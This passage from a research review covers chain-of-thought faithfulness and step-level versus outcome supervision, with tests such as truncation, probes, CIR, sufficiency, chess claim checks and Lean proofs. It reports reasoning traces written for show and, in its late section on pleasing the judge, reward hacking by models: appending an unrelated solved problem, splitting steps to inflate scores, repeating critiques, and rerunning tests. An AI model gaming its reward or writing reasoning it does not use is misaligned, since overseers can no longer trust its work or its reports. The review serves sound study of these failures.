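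In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They predicted each model's final answer from part of its trace in three ways: with a probe, by forcing an early answer, and by asking another model that could only read the text. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has an answer that it hasn't written down. They measured this as the difference in how fast the probe's accuracy and the text-reading model's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions need several steps. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

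One MMLU question is about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but the trace includes text about needing to "recall" the term and three passes through all four options. On a question about Python 3, the model first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. Partway through, it identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

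Training may well have encouraged the model to write a long trace for show on the history question. But the same model produced both traces, so the reason only one was for show has to lie in the questions.

The confound also makes it hard to compare models. Lanham and colleagues used a version of their test that takes less compute and compares a model's answers with and without a trace. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated it on three other model families and found that weak models often favour one option, such as A, whatever the question, so their two answers match even when they don't know the answer. Reordering the options between the two attempts lowered the rate of matching answers by as much as 73 percentage points.

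The other problem affects strong models. After this correction, the rate of matching answers correlated with accuracy at 0.91. Arithmetic explains some of this. If a model is right 95% of the time both with and without a trace, the two answers must match on at least 90% of questions. If it is right 40% of the time both ways, the answers could, in principle, never match. A developer who sees dependence on the trace fall during training should therefore check whether accuracy without a trace also rose during that period.

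### Changing the problem

Besides changing a problem's numbers, a developer can reword it, which should not change the answer. If the developer renames Beth to Tom, each person still gets 6 cookies.

Testing a model with new numbers takes more care, because it could pass with the same bad method that worked on the original problem. If 18 people share three batches of three dozen cookies, each gets 108/18 = 6, but adding batches to dozens also gives 3 + 3 = 6.

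Phan and colleagues tested whether their models recovered from planted errors only because they remembered the answers to well-known questions. They wrote unpublished problems in the style of GSM8K, and the models still recovered, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

This test comes closer than the earlier ones to testing soundness, but it applies to the method, not the written steps.

### Two measures and forty tasks

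Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked what happens to traces while a model trains on final answers. They defined two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a finer version of the truncation test:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p_k is the probability that the model gives its answer after seeing the question and only the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. In bits, it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one is 0% and the other 100%.

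Suppose we cut a cookie trace at four evenly spaced points, with the last cut at the end. If the probability of answering 6 is 10%, 10%, 50% and 100% at these points, the divergences from the final value are about 0.76, 0.76, 0.31 and 0, and their average is 0.46. If the probability is instead 90% at the first three points and 100% at the last, the average is 0.04.

Sufficiency of Reasoning measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the trace and had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, follow the rest to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a trace can pass with steps missing. It can also pass with wrong steps. For example, "44 pairs of 87" leads to 3,828 whether or not the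 model sees the question.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry, string manipulation and operations on grids of numbers, with rewards for the final answer only. CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the reasoning trace on those tasks made hardly any difference to the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

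Some traces had almost no content left. When the researchers trained a Llama model on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its trace ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

As a control, Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on each task in the same way but had it answer without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the two did about equally well, with the model that wrote traces 5 points behind on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model that wrote traces was 18 points ahead.

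This supports the easy-question explanation, except that here training itself had made the questions easy. The model learned to produce the answers directly, so training did not push it to improve its traces. Good traces would still have helped, though. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and used a stronger model, o3-mini, to write step-by-step solutions from the questions. They fine-tuned the small model on these traces, without the final answers, and then repeated the earlier training on answers.

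| Traces used for fine-tuning | CIR after training on answers | Sufficiency after training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy stopped improving at about 30% without the fine-tuning and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. So the model without traces had kept up with the model that wrote them on such tasks because those traces were useless, even though better reasoning could have helped. Training on answers can apparently strengthen a good way of reasoning that the model already has, but doesn't reliably find one. Consistent with this, tasks with low CIR or sufficiency before training usually still had low values afterwards.

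An added reward also repaired the traces, without a stronger model to imitate:

reward = score for the answer + CIR, or reward = score for the answer + sufficiency

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed any restatement of the question before scoring. A model could also, in principle, raise its CIR score by learning to answer badly whenever its trace is cut short. The rise in sufficiency makes this less likely to be the main explanation. Neither reward measures whether the steps are correct.

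Trace quality doesn't always decline. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, training on answers raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, sufficiency generally rose during training, although CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. Outcome supervision seems most likely to produce traces that the model doesn't use when the model is small and can learn the task without them.

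### Which supervision caused it?

If a test shows that a finished model barely uses its reasoning traces, the cause could be the reward for correct answers, the questions, the pretraining or the traces that the model imitated earlier. More tests on the same model can't separate these causes, because all of them were part of its training.

A paired design can. A developer makes copies of one starting model and trains them on the same problems for the same length of time, changing only the supervision. If D is a measure of dependence such as CIR, then for two kinds of supervision, A and B:

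effect of choosing A over B = (D after A − D before) − (D after B − D before) = D after A − D after B

Suppose D falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after outcome supervision, and from 0.30 to 0.12 in a copy trained with step labels. The choice of supervision then accounts for only 0.02 of the fall, though someone who tested only the first model would probably attribute all of it to the outcome reward. The other 0.18 comes from something the two copies share, perhaps practice that made the questions easier. A third copy, trained to answer without a trace, would help to check whether practice is the cause. Each kind of training also needs several runs, since a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance.

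Lee and colleagues used this design to compare answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces, but they scored only final answers. Yu and colleagues measured dependence on the traces, and their paired comparisons show what traces, early fine-tuning and added rewards each contribute. They didn't train a copy of the model on labels for individual steps, so their experiment can't show whether process supervision would have kept the model dependent on its traces.

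The table shows how the tests relate to the three senses of genuine reasoning. The answer-first rate and the anchoring measures are evidence about whether the model worked forward, because they are based on signs in a trace that the answer was already known. Direct evidence of soundness requires someone to check the steps, as in the benchmarks for locating errors.

| Test | Is the trace sound? | Does the answer depend on it? | Did the model work forward? | What can mislead |
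|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short, including CIR | No evidence | Direct evidence | Weak evidence | Easy questions, and the demand for an early answer |
| Adding a mistake | No evidence | Direct evidence | No evidence | Models that notice the mistake and repair it |
| Planting a hint | No evidence | No evidence | Some evidence | Omissions for brevity, and graders that disagree |
| Probing activations before the trace | No evidence | Only if pushing the activations changes the answer | Some evidence | Early guesses that the trace could still overturn |
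| Changing the problem | Indirect evidence, about the method | No evidence | No evidence | Variants on which a shortcut also works |
| Sufficiency | Weak evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Wrong steps that lead clearly to an answer |
| Training a copy without traces | No evidence | Indirect evidence | No evidence | Traces too poor to help |

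## Step supervision that does not depend on the answer

Rewarding a model for relying on its trace doesn't make the steps right. To supervise the steps themselves, a developer needs labels that can mark a step wrong even in a trace that reaches the right answer. With R = 1 for a correct answer, the requirement is

Pr(marked wrong | step is wrong, R = 1) > Pr(marked wrong | step is right, R = 1)

An outcome filter fails this test because it marks no step wrong when R = 1, so both sides are zero. People, programs, language models and proof checkers can pass the test by examining the step, though the answer often still influences their labels.

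### People who read every step

PRM800K, from Lightman and colleagues, contains about 800,000 human labels on solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, was easy to verify and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. To join the project, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

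Under these instructions, a labeler would mark "4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies" as negative. But the dataset has few steps like it, because most of its solutions have wrong answers. The researchers chose wrong-answer solutions that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. PRM800K therefore mainly shows where failed solutions go wrong. What a model learns from it partly carries over to right-answer solutions, since Zhang and colleagues' model trained on PRM800K found far more of the mistakes in those solutions than the one trained on rollout labels.

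The largest PRM, built on GPT-4, picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer from 100 attempts at each problem 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 61.3% for a majority vote. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions.

A fair comparison needed both kinds of label on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of the labellers. They trained small reward models on three versions of the labels and had each pick from 500 solutions per problem:

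- The large PRM labelled each step.
- The large PRM gave one label to each whole solution.
- The answer key gave one label to each whole solution.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The PRM's whole-solution labels also clearly beat the answer key, which the researchers attribute to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. This second result is useful evidence about circularity. Neither the whole-solution labels nor the answer key shows where a mistake is, so being able to reject a solution with a right answer seems to have helped on its own.

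They caution that competition problems of this kind may make answer keys look weaker than they are, and they consider the PRM's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline for outcome supervision. The test also checked only final answers, so it doesn't show how sound the reasoning in the chosen solutions was.

Several newer datasets use people mainly for test sets and difficult cases. For *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a given text, three language models labelled 160,000 traces. People labelled a test set of 437 traces, chosen because the models disagreed about them. *OPV* (2025) describes a verifier whose developers devote 80% of their expert labelling to the solutions it judges least consistently. For *MM-THEBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about images, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the steps and people spent about 120 hours checking them.

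Many of these annotators can see the answer. Annotators for *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, see the correct answer on screen, and the official solution if there is one. Pandit and colleagues also gave their annotators official solutions. Without this help, annotators might miss mistakes or reject correct steps on problems this hard. But Yeadon and colleagues' experiment with false answers is a reason to worry about labels made this way, although it tested models rather than people.

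### When the experts disagree

Hiding the answer makes labels more independent, but they can still be wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked experts to mark flawed sentences in arguments written by GPT models. Two experts read each argument about medicine or Lojban, an invented language, and three read each argument about law.

| Subject | Sentences faulted by at least one expert | Share of these faulted by only one |
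|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 149 | 30% |
| Evidence law | 150 | 39% |
| Lojban | 1,410 | 22% |
| Surgical medicine | 1,077 | 44% |

Majority votes can settle some disagreements between annotators, but the rest may have to be discarded. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs in science and logic, three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the data, mainly where no majority agreed.

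Recchia and colleagues also had pairs of clinicians review GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions without the answer key. The questions were chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet on 97 questions neither clinician in the pair chose the official answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, so they left these questions out of their results, which means the answer key still affected which of the blind labels they used.

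In the same project, programmers reviewed GPT-4's arguments about whether 648 short programs worked, and found problems in 323 of the arguments that reached the right verdict. GPT-4 had originally missed the bugs in the faulty programs, so the researchers got arguments for the right verdict on those programs by telling it that there was a bug. Many of the arguments were therefore answer-conditioned, which may partly explain why half were flawed.

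### Claims that a program can look up

A program applies the same standard every time, but it needs claims it can check. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to write their reasoning as a series of such claims, a method they call verifiable process supervision. They tested it mainly on chess:

1. They built 10,000 example traces from positions analysed by Stockfish, a strong chess program. Each trace considers three moves in fixed phrases, with claims about what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win.
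2. They fine-tuned a model on these traces to teach it the format.
3. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted the claims and compared them with the rules of chess or Stockfish's analysis.
4. The reward combined a score for the format, a score for the chosen move and a weighted average of the scores for the claims. The kinds of claim that the model got wrong most often had the most weight.

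A claim about the chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and the credit falls linearly to zero at 10 points. A claim of 84% when Stockfish gives 87% scores 1 − 2.9/9.9, or about 0.71. That score stays the same even if the model then picks the best move.

The table compares this method with outcome supervision, both starting from the same example traces. The last column shows how often the model chose the move rated highest in its own trace.

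| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Choice matched trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
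| Llama-8B, reward for the move and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the reasoning much worse. The Llama model, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, contradicted its own ratings in almost 70% of positions. Rewarding the claims as well prevented this without lowering accuracy. The average errors partly reflect omissions, because each missing claim counted as a 100-point error.

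The researchers tested the models on the same measures they had trained them on, so an outside comparison is useful. Three language models gave traces from Qwen3-8B an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 when it had trained with checked claims, and 2.6 when it had trained on moves alone, without example traces. The two versions were equally accurate.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B got about 76% of the answers right whether the researchers rewarded only its answers or also the claims in its traces. The share of correct calculations in the traces was 66% with answer rewards alone and 91% with both. But the check on claims covers only arithmetic, so it would pass "4 + 2 = 6" and miss the mistake of using that sum for Beth's cookies.

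The method still depends partly on outcomes. The reward includes the score for the chosen move, and Stockfish's win probability is an estimate of later success, like a rollout label. Claims about captures and checks do not depend on outcomes, because the rules of chess determine whether they are true.

Kim and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini as the judge of the reasoning. Two other models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated traces from the model trained with this judge at 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for the version with checked claims. The judge-trained model's traces often read like thinking out loud, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini scored a self-questioning style as careful reasoning. This is an impression from reading the traces, and a stronger judge might not make the same error. The judge also lengthened training by about 25%, while the program's checks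 added only about 3% because the researchers had run Stockfish in advance.

### Where a judge's own labels come from

Programs can't check most reasoning this way, so developers often use language models as judges. If a judge was trained on labels that depended on the answer, its verdicts may depend on the answer too.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoided answer keys by working on proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a judge to list a proof's flaws and predict its score without a reference solution. If the mathematicians' score was s and the judge's was s′, the judge's reward for the score was

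1 − |s′ − s|

Rewarding the judge only for its score recreates the original problem in the judge. It gets full marks for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if it invents the flaw, much as a model does for "4 + 2 = 6". The researchers therefore had mathematicians score the judge's analyses, trained a second judge on those scores, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first judge's predicted scores stayed equally accurate. But those ratings came from the second judge, so the first may partly have learned to write analyses that the second rates highly.

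Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws. After many rounds of revision, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs.

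Here the labels came from experts who had read the proofs, except in the last two rounds of training, when the judges supplied them. In those rounds, a proof got a 1 if repeated analyses found no flaw that the second judge confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements, but a proof with a type of gap that every analysis missed would get a 1, and the next judge would learn to accept that type of gap.

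Other judges are given the answer when they label steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used a Llama model to label steps in GSM8K solutions, with a prompt that included the correct final answer. The model could still reject a bad step in a solution that reached the correct answer, but its labels aren't independent of that answer.

Another option is to count a judge's score only when the answer is right. Yang and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program is correct. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, similarly score a statement's citations only if the statement contains the correct answer. Among successful attempts, such rules can favour sound ones over unsound ones, which an outcome filter can't do, but they give no credit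 for good work in failed attempts.

### A rubric multiplied by usefulness

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, worried that a judge might reward reasoning that reads well but doesn't help. They split the task between a planner, which writes the reasoning, and an executor, a fixed model that uses it to write the answer or program. The planner's reward was

0.5 × (1 if the executor succeeds, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × quality × uplift

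Quality is a score from 0 to 1 from a reward model trained on a rubric of criteria, such as whether the steps are coherent. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, usually estimated from three attempts with the reasoning and three without. If the executor succeeds in all three attempts with the reasoning and one of the three without it, uplift is 0.67. If it also succeeds in the attempt that sets the first term, reasoning with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.80, and reasoning with a quality of 0.2 earns 0.57.

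For Qwen2.5-7B on programming tasks, the full reward raised average accuracy to 54.9%, compared with 52.3% when the researchers rewarded only the executor's success. Adding the quality score without multiplying it by uplift gave 51.6%, slightly worse than leaving the score out.

This reward depends on the answer because uplift counts correct answers, so shortcuts that help produce them get credit. If reasoning lowers the executor's success rate, the formula also penalises good reasoning more than bad. With an uplift of −0.33, the penalty is about 0.15 for a quality of 0.9 but only about 0.03 for a quality of 0.2.

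The quality score also depends partly on the final answer. The reward model is given only the problem and the reasoning, but the language model that labelled its training data was also given the final answer or code, and one criterion was whether the reasoning supported it. To make the flawed maths traces, the researchers told a model to insert errors and make each trace imply a wrong answer. The reward model therefore had few examples of bad reasoning with a right answer, which is the case that matters most here. It could do well in training by learning which maths traces lead to the correct result.

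### Proofs in which every step counts

A proof in a formal language such as Lean is a chain of inferences, each of which must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Lean rejects the whole proof if any inference fails. As Shao and colleagues note, a proof that compiles is guaranteed to be correct. Rewarding a model for passing this check therefore also rewards valid steps, without separate step labels.

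In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians don't need to search it for an invalid step, however long it is.

People still need to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the original question. Lean would accept a proof of "4 + 2 = 6" because the statement is true, even though the question was about four batches of two dozen cookies. For advanced mathematics, writing the right statement can take substantial work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, as part of a project to formalise the theory of that function. A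 mistake in such a statement could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Lean also can't check a separate explanation in English. A model could find a proof by trial and error, then rationalise it with a neat argument it never used. The formal proof would be sound, but the English explanation could contain mistakes.

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Lean to train models on logic questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts. The model argues for each verdict in turn and writes Lean proofs for "true" and "false". Each argument gets its own reward, which depends partly on whether Lean accepts the proof. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 92.7% when the whole response shared one reward for the answer and format. Swapping the separate rewards for "true" and "false" lowered accuracy to 72.8%, so it matters which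 passage a reward applies to.

Most of the improvement came from translating the problems into Lean and then training with random rewards. The translation raised accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0%, and the training raised it further to 91.9%. Chen and colleagues measured only whether the final verdicts were right, so the effect on the soundness of the arguments is unclear.

These rewards also depend partly on the correct answer, because each argument gets credit for fitting it. An argument for "unknown" has no proof to check. AI tools translated the problems, and the researchers kept the translations that passed Lean's checks and, when the answer was "true" or "false", an additional proof check. As with other outcome filters, a translation that changed a problem's meaning could pass if the answer was still provable.

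### Models that learn to please the judge

Any judge that isn't a proof checker may have weaknesses that a model can exploit. *ScalePRM* reports that models trained against a step judge learned to add a solved but unrelated problem to the end of their answers. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell to nearly zero.

Other models raised their reward by changing the number of steps. If the reward is the share of steps that are correct, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 75%. Splitting each correct step into ten trivial ones raises the score to 30/31, or 97%, without fixing the mistake. Under another reward in the same experiments, models put the whole solution into a single step to get a perfect score of one out of one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) mentions other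 studies in which models added needless correct steps or used very few steps, without getting more answers right.

Judges that score agents have similar weaknesses. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a rule that rewards repeated attempts to fix a problem, which an agent can satisfy by running the same test again and again. The paper adds programs that check for such behavior. These programs can only subtract from the reward, so an agent can't increase its reward by satisfying them.

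Outcome supervision can help expose this kind of hacking. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, so a developer who checked only the process reward would have seen an improvement.

All of these methods also need some agreement about what a correct step is. Chess and formal logic have exact rules, and mathematicians usually agree on whether a line of a proof follows. In surgical medicine, however, the experts in Recchia and colleagues' study often disagreed about individual sentences. A developer could train only on the sentences the experts agreed about, but the model would get no guidance on the ones where even experts need help. Recchia and colleagues leave open whether a model trained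 on step labels from mathematics would learn to find mistakes in medicine or law.
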